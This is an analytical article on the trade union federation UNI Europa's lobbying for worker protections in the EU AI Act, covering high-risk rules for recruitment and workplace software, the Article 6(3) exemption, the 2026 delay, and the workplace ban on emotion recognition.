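# UNI Europa's lobbying on worker protections in the EU AI Act

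## UNI Europa and the making of the AI Act

UNI Europa is the European federation of service-sector trade unions. From 2019 it pressed the European Union to take workers into account in its rules on artificial intelligence, and from April 2021 it focused mainly on the AI Act, the EU regulation on the sale and use of AI systems. The federation wanted strict rules for all workplace AI, limits on the surveillance of workers, and a guaranteed say for unions when employers bring in new systems. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and includes some of these measures.

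### The federation and the ETUC

UNI Europa has its headquarters in Brussels and says it represents 7 million workers in 272 national unions across 50 countries. UNI Europa's *Our mission* (2021) and Eurofound's *UNI Europa* also give 7 million workers, but the first counts 242 unions and the second 320. Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, lists the sectors as commerce, post and logistics, IT and telecommunications, finance, temporary agency work, cleaning and security, printing, media, tourism, hairdressing, gaming and sport. According to the figures in UNI Europa's *Agency Workers*, finance accounts for 1.5 million workers.

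Employers in some of these trades already use software to hire people or time their work, although unions and employers disagree about how much. *European social partners' approaches to Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Management* (Holtgrewe and Dworsky, 2024) reports a UNI Europa interviewee's estimate that one large staffing agency used algorithms for about 80% of its matching and recruiting. The staffing industry's association told the researchers it saw little in use beyond chatbots.

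UNI Europa is one of ten European federations in the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), the umbrella body of European unions, which also has 93 national confederations as members, according to LobbyFacts' *European Trade Union Confederation* (2025). Oliver Roethig, who has led UNI Europa since May 2011, also sits on the ETUC's Executive Committee, according to Bruegel's *Oliver Roethig*. The federations divide the lobbying among themselves. When the Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018, they agreed on a single candidate, Thiébaut Weber of the ETUC, who became the only trade unionist among its 52 members.

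### How the Act works and how it came about

The Commission ranked AI uses by the harm they could do and attached heavier duties to the more dangerous ones. The law bans uses in the top tier, such as social scoring by public authorities. The second tier is high-risk systems, which a company may sell only after a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The third tier carries only disclosure duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The rest is minimal risk, where companies follow the high-risk requirements only if they choose to, as Holtgrewe, Junte and colleagues (2024) note in *Developments in Algorithmic Management from an IR-perspective*. Most of the uses that worry unions, from sorting job applicants to monitoring performance, are high-risk if they fall under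 the Act's special duties at all.

Those duties fall on two kinds of company. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, called the "user" in the 2021 proposal, uses the system under its own authority. If a supermarket chain buys a program to rank job applications, the software firm is the provider and the supermarket is the deployer. The applicants are neither, and the same is true of cashiers whose shifts are planned by another program.

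The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Under the EU's ordinary procedure, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each adopt a position and then negotiate a common text with the Commission in closed talks called trilogues. The Council agreed its position in December 2022. Parliament followed on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, as recorded in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, Parliament held its final vote in March 2024, and the Act entered into force that August. Its duties for high-risk systems were due to start later, and on 16 June 2026 Parliament voted to postpone them further by approving the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, as Agence Europe reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU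 rules*.

Unions gained more at the Parliament stage than at any other. Holtgrewe, Junte and colleagues write that Parliament's June 2023 version included the demands of unions and civil society groups. Negotiators in the trilogue then added conditions to keep the high-risk category from becoming broader than the Council wanted. A demand that UNI Europa made in 2021 could therefore win Parliament's support and still not make it into the final text.

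### Before the proposal

UNI Europa had a position on AI well before the AI Act was proposed. When the Commission consulted on draft ethics guidelines for AI, which were finalised in April 2019, UNI Europa raised concerns about working conditions, skills, equality and safety.

A much fuller statement followed in November 2019 from the federation's section for information, communication, technology and services (ICTS). UNI Europa (2019) called for "humans in command", meaning that people stay in control of all technology, and discussed data at length. An employer who wants software to judge work has to measure more of it, at more points. UNI Europa objected that this invades workers' privacy and leads them to focus on what they know the system counts. Time spent on the social side of work, or on initiatives outside the job description, becomes worthless in the evaluation, so the data give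 a false picture of the job.

As a remedy, UNI Europa proposed that employers and unions negotiate what the data are for, which data nobody may collect, and who is responsible for storing or selling them. A joint council or an existing works council would oversee this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already required companies to document some of it, but UNI Europa pointed out that unions did not necessarily have a right to see the documents or to bargain over the data's purpose. It also wanted employers who profit from selling data about work to share the proceeds with the workers. UNI Europa meant these as proposals for collective bargaining, to be adapted by country and sector, and was not yet drafting demands for legislation.

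The Commission published its White Paper on AI, the first outline of a future law, on 19 February 2020. Roethig (2020) gave it a polite but rather cool welcome the next day in an editorial, *Commission's AI policy*. He approved of its attention to risks and its plans for training. He mainly objected that the Commission mentioned unions and employers only in general terms and missed the importance of social dialogue (negotiation and consultation between them) at every stage from design to use. He also called it "somewhat naïve" to think that more data alone would lift the European economy. By now he described social dialogue as a complement to regulation.

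On 12 January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, UNI Europa signed *Civil society call for the introduction of red lines* (2021), an open letter from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. The signatories, about sixty organisations, asked the Commission for legal limits on AI that violates fundamental rights, and listed the surveillance of workers among their concerns. UNI Europa and the British App Drivers and Couriers Union were the only trade unions that signed.

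The letter is weak evidence of what UNI Europa itself cared about most. Its five worked examples are biometric mass surveillance, border control, social scoring and access to benefits, predictive policing, and criminal justice. The third briefly mentions workplace monitoring, alongside the monitoring of students, and the closing demands do not mention work. Even *Civil society calls for AI red lines*, UNI Europa's notice announcing its signature, omits worker surveillance from its list of concerns, though it refers readers to the federation's own paper on AI at the workplace.

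### The comments of June 2021

UNI Europa set out its view of the Act mainly in a six-page paper, *Comments on the Commission proposal for a regulation laying down harmonized rules* (2021), which a working group of its ICTS section prepared. The Association of Nordic Engineers (ANE) was a member of the group, and ANE (2021) traces its contribution to an AI hackathon it held with technical experts and developers the year before. That may be why a trade union paper about workers under surveillance also says more than once that nobody should blame the individual developer for a system's wrong decisions.

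The first half of the paper sets out concerns under four headings: the participation of workers, AI systems in employment, conformity assessment, and transparency with human oversight. The second half lists demands under three: participation, data and surveillance, and skills. The two sets of headings do not fully correspond; for example, the demand that the law treat all workplace AI as high-risk appears under data and surveillance. The demands also vary widely in detail. UNI Europa asked for union seats in the governance of the new European AI Board, and for liability along the whole chain of companies that make and use an illegal system. It also asked for a ban on cameras that monitor people working at home, and for negotiations over measures such as "average handling time", the minutes a contact-centre worker spends on each call. Finally, it wanted safeguards for stronger national laws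 and for workers' rights to consultation.

UNI Europa's central complaint was that "workers are not mentioned in the proposal". The Commission had defined only "users", and at work the user is the employer, the HR manager or the line manager. The complaint is not literally true, because the proposal's list of high-risk uses had an entry for employment and "workers management", which UNI Europa itself cites a page later. But it holds for the duties the proposal imposed. Article 13, on transparency, required providers to explain a high-risk system to its users. In the supermarket example, the software firm would have to tell the supermarket how the ranking program works, but nothing in the article would make the supermarket tell the applicants or the staff. UNI Europa concluded that the draft contained no information, consultation or protection for workers.

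The gap arose because the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, led the work on AI, rather than its employment department. Holtgrewe and Dworsky describe the result as a market regulation in which work was something of an afterthought. Such rules deal with the company that makes a product and the customer who buys it, and have no obvious place for the people on whom the customer uses it.

UNI Europa's paper exists in two versions, a draft of 15 June and a later text of 21 June. The later text changes "employees" to "workers" in many places, including the first heading, where "Employees' participation" becomes "Workers' participation". One mention of employees' involvement in a Norwegian agreement remains. The other edits are small. "Supply chain" becomes "value chain", and support for small companies becomes support "at sector level". The draft says that social dialogue is essential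 for informing workers about AI, and the later text adds collective bargaining.

UNI Europa did not explain these changes, so its reasons can only be inferred. In many legal systems an employee is someone with an employment contract, while "worker" can include agency staff and people who find jobs through platforms. The wider word fits UNI Europa's membership, which includes agency workers, and the proposal's own entry on employment, which extended to access to self-employment. It also suits the paper's complaint about the absence of workers, which would read oddly if the paper kept calling them something else. A wish for consistent terms would explain the change equally well, because the draft mixed the two words. The added references to the sector and to collective bargaining look more deliberate, because they bring the text closer to the central purpose of a federation of sectoral unions.

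UNI Europa's paper shares some of its demands and wording with the ETUC. The ETUC's Confederal Secretary, Isabelle Schömann, had written to members of the European Parliament (MEPs) on 7 June, and *European Trade Union Confederation Assessment of the AI regulation* (2021) makes several of the same demands as UNI Europa's paper. One sentence, that unions and workers' representatives "must be key actors in developing and implementing AI systems", is identical. Schömann presented it as an ETUC demand from the previous October, which suggests that UNI Europa took it from the ETUC. The points about cameras, call times and defending the individual developer appear only in UNI Europa's paper, so they better show what the service unions added.

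### The record of the lobbying

There is little public evidence of UNI Europa's own lobbying on the Act after June 2021. It co-signed a civil society statement on the Act in November 2021. In spring 2022 it urged MEPs to adopt the report of Parliament's special committee on AI, which the committee had approved that March, according to the minutes of the European Parliament (2022). UNI Europa singled out the report's call for a separate law on AI in the workplace. Web searches found no further paper by the federation on the Act from 2022 or 2023 and no amendments it proposed, although the Council and Parliament were both rewriting the text in those years. It may have sent amendments to MEPs privately.

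Lobby groups declare their staff and spending in the EU Transparency Register. For the ETUC, LobbyFacts shows costs of €1 million to €1.25 million in 2023 and 20 lobbyists with passes to Parliament. Searches found no comparable entry for UNI Europa, but only the register itself could confirm whether it has one. UNI Europa's meetings with MEPs about the Act have not been checked. The lists that MEPs publish would show only a minimum, because MEPs may still meet unregistered lobbyists, which Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear* calls a severe loophole. One Irish filing, Lobbying.ie's *Communications Workers' Union (CWU)*, names UNI Europa as a client, for a pledge on public procurement.

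Holtgrewe and Dworsky interviewed five European trade union experts in the summer of 2023, during the trilogue. The experts counted the left and progressive groups in Parliament as their main allies, along with the European Economic and Social Committee and digital rights groups such as EDRi. An official of industriAll, the manufacturing unions' federation, said that unions had aimed from the start for a separate law on AI at work and had tried only to limit the damage in the Act, not to fix it. UNI Europa's 2022 statement suggests that it shared this strategy, which would help to explain why it published so little on the Act itself.

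UNI Europa's interviewee, who had an interest in believing it, said that health, safety and employment got into the Act only through "extreme pressure" from civil society. The Commission's first draft, published in April 2021, already listed employment among the high-risk uses, so any pressure that put it there must have come earlier. UNI Europa's known contributions before then were a consultation reply, a position paper, an editorial and one of the sixty signatures on a joint text.

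## High-risk rules for recruitment and workplace AI

The Commission's 2021 proposal already listed employment among the high-risk uses, in point 4 of Annex III. In UNI Europa's summary, this point covered recruitment (advertising vacancies, screening applications, interviewing), decisions on promotion and dismissal, task allocation, and the monitoring and evaluation of performance and behaviour. UNI Europa wanted any AI system that "impacts on workers or working conditions" to be classed as high-risk, along with the data selected to feed it, whether or not the system's use was on the list.

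### The argument for covering all workplace AI

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list in Annex III as exhaustive, so a stand-alone system whose purpose is not on it is not subject to the high-risk duties, regardless of its effect on workers. UNI Europa expected that a list drafted in 2021 would fail to cover new software for managing workers. Article 7 let the Commission add uses, but only within the areas already listed, and UNI Europa objected that adding a system after it had caused harm was too late. It wanted the law to follow the precautionary principle and classify all software for managing workers as high-risk from the start.

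UNI Europa cited Article 7 in its support, where the criteria for adding a use to the high-risk list included harm to health, effects on fundamental rights, and an imbalance of power between those who use a system and those subject to it. The federation argued that employers always have more power than workers, and that any AI system that affects workers therefore meets the test.

Part of this argument is weaker than it looks, because employment was already a listed area and the restriction in Article 7 never stopped the Commission from adding a new workplace use. The objection about timing is better, because employers can install a new kind of software long before the Commission can add its use to the list. The Commission adds uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either of them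 can extend that period by three more. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final form of the AI Omnibus, keeps this procedure.

The imbalance of power between employer and worker is not enough to support UNI Europa's case, because it exists whatever software they use and so cannot separate a dangerous system from a harmless one. UNI Europa did name more specific harms, including employers gaining access to workers' data, surveillance reaching into homes and free time, and wrong or discriminatory decisions based on limited data. But many workplace systems do none of these things. UNI Europa is also inconsistent about how broad the high-risk category should be. In one part of the paper, it asks for every AI system "intended for implementation at work" to be included, which would cover the spam filter on the office email. Its formal demands cover only systems that affect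 workers or their conditions, which is easier to defend.

### How the wording changed

The final Act kept both parts of point 4, recruitment and the management of people already at work. Yusifli's *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* quotes the final wording in full. It differs in three places from UNI Europa's summary of the 2021 list.

| Subject | 2021 proposal | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
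| Job advertising | Advertising vacancies | Placing targeted job advertisements |
| Decisions about people at work | Promotion and termination | Also decisions "affecting terms of work-related relationships" |
| Task allocation | Task allocation, without a qualifier | Only where "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics" |

The change to job advertising probably matters least, because the final text mentions advertising only as an example of recruitment. The new words about the terms of work bring the Act closer to UNI Europa's phrase "working conditions", although there is no public evidence that the federation proposed them. The wording on task allocation is now narrower and no longer covers software that assigns work without regard to who the workers are or how they behave.

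### Outside checks and test schemes

The 2021 proposal let providers of employment systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves. UNI Europa called this inadequate and demanded that "competent authorities with the involvement of trade unions" assess these systems instead. It also wanted financial support for small companies so they could afford an outside assessment.

The federation was less clear about who should do the assessing. At one point it asked for a notified body, the EU's term for an organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. Many of these are private companies. Two bullets later it said that supervisors must not be private companies, and that an independent public body should look at all AI, high-risk or not. One body could test products before sale and another police their use, but the paper does not propose this.

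None of this became law. According to a recital of the 2026 regulation, biometric systems are the only ones on the Annex III list that currently involve outside assessment bodies. A firm that sells a program for ranking job applicants still assesses it alone, and the Act gives unions no part in the process.

UNI Europa also wanted to keep workplace AI out of regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test new systems for a limited time under an authority's supervision. It argued that research should first identify the social problems and hazards a system might cause in use. This demand also failed. Every member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, and the rules do not exclude workplace systems. Article 60 of the Act also allows providers to test Annex III systems outside a sandbox in real-world conditions, including in real workplaces. Providers can do this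 alone or with a future deployer, but they need a testing plan and must meet the article's other conditions.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

In a single line of its 2021 paper, UNI Europa asked what would happen if an organisation downgraded its own AI from high-risk to a lower level, and wanted a trustworthy body with the power to challenge this. The proposal then left little room for downgrading, since a system was high-risk if its purpose was on the list, but the problem later became much bigger.

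Some member states thought the list covered too much. Yusifli traces the exemption to a June 2022 options paper from the incoming Czech presidency of the Council. One option was to treat fully automated decisions as high-risk in all cases, but software that only advises a human as high-risk only if its output could cause serious harm. A note to Amnesty International's *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* describes the separate tests that the Council and Parliament then wrote. The Council would have excluded systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Under Parliament's version, a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers who thought their system posed no such risk had to notify a national authority, which had three months to respond.

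The ETUC attacked Parliament's test at the committee vote, in *MEPs leave workers’ rights loophole in AI Act*, and again after the plenary vote of 14 June 2023, in *AI*. It argued that nobody can establish in advance whether a workplace system's risk will be significant. Providers would admit that their product might pose some risk to workers, then call that risk insignificant. Notification would not stop them, because they could seek out the country with the weakest supervision. The ETUC wanted the words "significant risk" deleted. It overstated its case when it said the Commission's proposal also let manufacturers choose the risk category of their own technology. Under that proposal, manufacturers could assess their own compliance, but the risk category was set by the list.

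A program that converts CVs into a single format is used in recruitment but doesn't reject anyone. Without an exemption, its maker would face the same duties on risk management, documentation and human oversight as the maker of a program that picks the shortlist. Yusifli reports that lawmakers wanted the flexibility to exempt such tools, and wanted industry to be able to judge whether a system really influences decisions. Flexibility is a good reason to exempt minor tools, but a much weaker reason to let sellers decide which tools are minor.

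The 2023 civil society statement on Article 6, which Amnesty published, mainly opposed letting sellers decide whether their own AI systems were high-risk. It blamed the change on lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players" and asked legislators to restore the Commission's original wording. It warned of legal uncertainty, different interpretations across the member states, and authorities without the resources to check developers' decisions. Amnesty's version lists 118 signatories, including EDRi and a Spanish federation of journalists' unions, but not UNI Europa or the ETUC. UNI Europa may well have agreed with the statement, but the line about downgrading is the closest thing to a position of its own.

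Negotiators replaced both tests with a compromise, which appeared in the January 2024 draft. A system is high-risk if Annex III lists its intended purpose, unless the provider can show otherwise. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, this applies even when a human makes the final decision.

The provider must then ask whether the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, and EU data protection law names performance at work as an example. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. One that does not can escape if it meets at least one of four conditions, illustrated here from recruitment:

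- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into one format.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as polishing the language of a finished job advertisement.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, such as a shift in the way a company draws up its shortlists.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating applications before a recruiter reads them.

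Interpretations of the article differ on how much more the provider must show. Yusifli treats the absence of significant risk and of material influence on the decision as preconditions in addition to the four conditions. The European Commission's draft is less strict, requiring only one of the four conditions if the system does no profiling.

The provider makes this decision itself. Before selling the system, it must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment, but nobody has to approve it first, so the three-month window in Parliament's version was dropped. The Omnibus negotiators kept the registration duty but shortened the database entry.

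Yusifli also warns that companies often build workplace software in modules, each of which may look too minor to influence a decision even if together they largely determine it. The Commission's draft addresses this by requiring providers to classify several components as one system when they together influence an individual decision. However, the draft is only guidance. The Commission took comments on it until 23 June 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), and searches found no final version.

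The exception for profiling addresses much of the ETUC's objection. Software that scores or compares individual workers will nearly always profile them, so its provider cannot simply declare the risk insignificant. Software that shapes people's work without evaluating anyone is harder to classify.

### Three tools under three texts

The supermarket chain in the earlier example uses one program to rank applicants and another to plan shifts. A third, in its customer service centre, times each call and scores the person who took it. The shift planner uses only expected customer numbers and holds no information about how individual cashiers behave.

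| Tool | 2021 proposal | UNI Europa's demand | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranker | High-risk, provider assesses | High-risk, outside assessment | High-risk, provider assesses |
| Call-time monitor | High-risk, provider assesses | High-risk, outside assessment | High-risk, provider assesses |
| Rota planner | Arguable | High-risk, outside assessment | Unsettled |

The CV ranker is the simplest case. All three texts make it high-risk, and the exemption does not apply because the tool evaluates individual applicants. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm summary, notes that the Commission's draft gives such tools as an example of high-risk AI. UNI Europa's proposal would have changed only who checks the tool.

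The call-time monitor is also high-risk because it evaluates performance, though a plain timer that only calculated averages might not count as AI. But no risk category would give unions the say that UNI Europa wanted over call-time targets. A monitor can be accurate, well documented and free of bias and still enforce a target that leaves no time to help a confused customer.

Only the rota planner shows what the wider category would have added. Under the 2021 text, whether the planner is high-risk depends on whether giving someone a shift counts as allocating a task. The final text covers task allocation only when it is based on behaviour or personal traits, which the planner ignores, but the new phrase about the terms of work may still cover it. Yusifli reads point 4 as covering software that adjusts working hours. The draft guidance is less clear. The law firm McCann FitzGerald reports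 that it treats shift schedulers as high-risk when they use behavioural signals such as punctuality, but *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI*, from the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes shift-scheduling algorithms in general as presumptively high-risk.

Even if point 4 covers the planner, its provider could try to claim the exemption, because the planner does no profiling. A program that sets the rota by itself would have trouble meeting any of the four conditions. One that drafts a rota for a manager to revise might qualify as preparatory, but a manager's signature alone would not be enough. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, points out that a tool which materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a human makes the decision.

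This uncertainty supports UNI Europa's case for a wider category. Yusifli warns that software built to optimise schedules can fail to account for breaks and downtime, and that such harms are hard to foresee. Cashiers can lose hours or rest because of scheduling software even if it does not evaluate them.

### The delay to December 2027

The duties for all these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the date to its own later decision that technical standards and other compliance tools were ready. Parliament and the Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas recounts in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to Bracy's *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

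After Parliament's vote in June, the Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. A timeline from the European Parliament's research service, *AI Act* (2025), dates the adoption to 29 May, which cannot be right because Parliament had not yet voted. The regulation is dated 8 July. It was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

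Under the amended Article 113, the high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The delay covers employers' duty to inform workers about high-risk systems, but not the ban on emotion recognition at work, which already applies. The Omnibus did not change the employment entry in Annex III or the four conditions of Article 6(3).

Missing standards were one of the official reasons for the delay. A provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards can presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements, so where providers assess themselves, the standards largely replace outside assessment. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The ETUC had objected in 2023 to leaving fundamental rights to a standards process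 led by private business interests.

Industry wanted more than a postponement. Bracy reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association called it the "bare minimum". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the demands on high-risk systems are themselves excessive and that the EU has only given itself more time.

For some products the delay will be much longer than sixteen months. Under Article 111, the Act's high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was already on the market on 2 December 2027 unless its design changes significantly after that date. A software firm that lawfully sells even one copy of its CV ranker in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same model to new customers without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no final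 deadline for those used by private employers.

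## The ban on emotion recognition at work

Emotion recognition software uses biometric data such as facial expressions, tone of voice or brain activity to infer what people feel or intend. Stefania Marassi's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Wolters Kluwer) names HireVue and Cogito among the companies that have developed it for employers. Vendors claim it can detect stress, attention or job satisfaction during recruitment and in everyday work such as taking calls.

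The Commission's April 2021 proposal did not ban emotion recognition at work. It listed emotion recognition as high-risk only when police, migration, asylum or border authorities used it. Other users mainly had to tell people that they were exposed to it. An employer's system could still be high-risk if it screened applicants or evaluated performance, because point 4 of Annex III covered those uses whatever the technology.

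Searches found no explanation from the Commission of why the bans left out employers. It may have seen software that reads a candidate's face as just another recruitment tool, because the proposal classified systems by purpose.

### From a complaint to a full ban

In June 2021 UNI Europa described new systems that combine image and voice analysis to recognise emotions, analyse personality or detect lies. It called all of them "highly unreliable", especially among people of different ethnic or cultural backgrounds. It also complained that their legal status was unclear, because the proposal did not prohibit them but UNI Europa could not tell which high-risk category they might fall under.

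UNI Europa demanded a ban on the biometric identification and monitoring of workers, but it did not ask for a ban on emotion recognition by name. It argued that employers should not use face recognition to track and control staff, because the data do not show how motivated or productive a person will be. It also wanted a ban on harmful surveillance practices, such as "neuro-surveillance", the monitoring of brain activity. Read literally, a ban on biometric monitoring would cover many tools, including software that analyses a worker's voice for anger, but UNI Europa never made that connection.

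In a joint opinion of 18 June 2021, the EU's data protection authorities called the use of AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and said the law should prohibit it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. They would have allowed exceptions for health or research. The opinion came out between the two versions of UNI Europa's paper, and the later version, dated 21 June, did not take up the proposed ban.

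Five months later, on 30 November 2021, UNI Europa backed a ban on emotion recognition everywhere, not only at work, by signing a joint statement published in EDRi's *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021). Nine other organisations drafted the text. According to a note, it was a baseline agreement, and some signatories had more specific or more extensive positions. By signing, UNI Europa accepted a full ban, but it may not have made it a priority.

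Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 included a ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education, and by police and border authorities. As the trilogue began in July, civil society groups again asked for a general ban in Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*. UNI Europa is not on the published list of signatories. It gave no reason, but it may not have signed because the demand appeared under a heading on surveillance by security, police and migration authorities, and because Parliament had already voted for the part that mattered most to unions.

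In the December 2023 deal, negotiators kept the ban for workplaces and education, as the European Parliament announced, but dropped it for police and border authorities.

### What Article 5(1)(f) prohibits

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Article 5(1)(f) forbids companies to sell, put into service or use AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to software firms as well as employers. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover, the highest level in the Act.

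Lawmakers gave two reasons for the ban in Recital 44, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs. One was the imbalance of power at work and in education. The other was UNI Europa's point about reliability: people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and the same person may express them differently at different times. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC cites a study in which facial recognition services from Face++ and Microsoft were more likely to read anger and other negative emotions into the faces of black basketball players than of white ones.

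These reasons support bans of different scope. If the software doesn't work, that is a reason to ban it everywhere, including at borders and in shops, and the American privacy group EPIC (2024) argues for a ban in all contexts partly on this basis. The imbalance of power explains why the ban covers workplaces and schools, but not why it leaves out asylum seekers, who have less power than most employees. For workers, the argument from power is probably more durable, because it would still hold if the software improved. CIPPIC likewise argues that even a fully accurate system would let employers control staff more closely.

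### A contact centre under the guidelines

The European Commission published its interpretation in *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban took effect. It formally adopted the guidelines that July, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). They are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say. But they discuss call centres directly, so they can be applied to the supermarket chain's customer service centre.

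| Software | What it analyses | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Mood monitor | Agents' voices or webcam images | Prohibited |
| Voice coach | Agents' voices, for training only | Allowed if the results cannot affect their employment |
| Anger alert | Customers' voices | Allowed, but high-risk |
| Message analysis | The words agents write | Outside the ban |
| Typing analysis | The way agents type, to infer emotions | Prohibited |

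The ban applies even if the employer means well. The Commission's examples of prohibited uses include software that tracks the emotional tone of video calls to prevent conflict in a team. The ban also protects job applicants, trainees, contractors and the self-employed, and applies to virtual workplaces. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data protection authority reads it as covering people who work from home.

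The voice coach is harder to justify from the text of the Act, because Article 5(1)(f) has exceptions for medical and safety reasons but none for training. The Commission nevertheless allows it if the people responsible for HR do not see the results and the results do not affect appraisal or promotion. In a small contact centre, the team leader who coaches an agent may also write the agent's appraisal, and it is hard to see how the agent could check that the coaching results did not affect it.

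Software may also record an obvious expression as long as it doesn't infer the feeling behind it. The Commission accepts, for example, a broadcaster counting how often its presenters smile. By the same logic, the contact centre could log every time an agent raises her voice but could not label her angry, although any manager who reads the log can draw that conclusion. Marassi warns that developers could use this distinction to pass off emotion recognition as merely detecting expressions.

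Customers' voices fall outside the ban because the customers are not at work. The Commission mentions that the software could help staff cope with angry callers. But an employer could also use callers' moods to judge its agents. If the supermarket ranks its agents by how many customers end the call angry, the software has inferred only the customers' emotions, so the ban probably does not apply. The ranking would still be high-risk because it evaluates performance. Customers also have a right to know about the software. The Brussels Times' *New EU rules seek to expose AI interactions from August 2026* reports that from 2 August 2026 deployers must tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition.

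UC3M's *Analysis of legal and employment implications of automated emotion recognition systems* describes a Hungarian bank that used one program to assess the emotions of both customers and employees on calls. The bank used it to manage complaints, monitor call quality and make staff more efficient. In February 2022, the national data protection authority applied the GDPR and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in voices altogether. It also imposed a fine of about €650,000, which a court later upheld, according to Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025). The AI Act's ban would cover only the part of the program aimed at employees, so data protection law remains more useful against the rest.

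The ban does not cover written text, because the Commission limits it to emotions inferred from biometric data. The supermarket could therefore scan the agent's chat messages for signs of frustration, but it could not do the same with her typing rhythm, which is biometric.

A court could reject this limit and read the ban more broadly, because Article 5(1)(f) does not mention biometric data. The Commission takes the condition from the Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system", a term the article does not use, so that the ban matches the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The guidelines also leave open a common case, in which software transcribes a call and then looks for emotions in the text rather than the voice.

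### The medical and safety exceptions

The medical exception allows, for example, software that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. An employer could measure stress or lapses of concentration in people who handle dangerous chemicals, but could not use the data to judge their performance. Even then, the Commission expects the employer to show a specific need and to check whether something less intrusive would work.

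The Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic software must be a certified medical device. General stress monitoring remains prohibited, as does software to detect burnout or depression among staff. This matters for offices because employers' wellness programmes there are often closely linked to tracking productivity, as Marassi points out.

Safety is a good reason for an exception if the software prevents accidents. UNI Europa accepted a similar exception in 2021, when it opposed permanent monitoring of workers except where monitoring made physically dangerous work safer. But lawmakers had justified the ban partly on the grounds that emotion recognition is unreliable. A system that cannot tell whether a cashier is happy may also misjudge whether a crane driver is too anxious to work, and a false reading could give the employer unwarranted confidence that the driver is fit to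 work.

This objection has less force against fatigue detection, which does not need the exception because the Act treats pain and fatigue as physical states, not emotions. Marassi describes a headband that reads brain waves to detect fatigue and moments of sleep, and warns the wearer of danger. The headband may save lives in transport or mining, but it is also a form of the neuro-surveillance that worried UNI Europa. The Act does not specify whether stress is an emotion or a physical state. The Commission's refusal to allow general stress monitoring suggests that it counts stress as an emotion, though the Commission does not say so directly.

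### Surveillance outside the ban

Most of UNI Europa's demands on surveillance had nothing to do with emotions, and the ban does not meet them:

- **Cameras in workers' homes.** UNI Europa wanted no camera monitoring there at all. The ban prevents an employer from reading emotions through a home worker's webcam, but not from using the webcam to check that she is at her desk.
- **Permanent monitoring.** Outside dangerous work, UNI Europa opposed it by cameras or any other means. The ban applies only if the system infers emotions.
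- **Face recognition for tracking staff.** The Act's ban on live face recognition in public places concerns the police, not employers.
- **Software that constantly reports on workers' activities.** UNI Europa named the product Nexthink and asked for strong regulation. Counting clicks or idle minutes is not emotion recognition.
- **Neuro-surveillance.** The ban covers brain data that an employer uses to infer boredom or anxiety, but not to detect fatigue.

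Personality analysis, which UNI Europa had criticised together with emotion recognition, also appears to fall outside the ban, because a personality trait is not an emotion. Some of these systems are high-risk, and data protection law or stricter national rules may limit them further.

Unions gained something from the neighbouring ban in Article 5(1)(g), which prohibits systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by characteristics such as race, political opinions or trade union membership. UNI Europa had complained that employers use AI to make presumptions about workers and categorise them. The ban addresses that complaint only for the characteristics it lists, so software that uses an applicant's face to class her as unmotivated would be prohibited only if it fell under the ban on emotion recognition.

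### Enforcement and review

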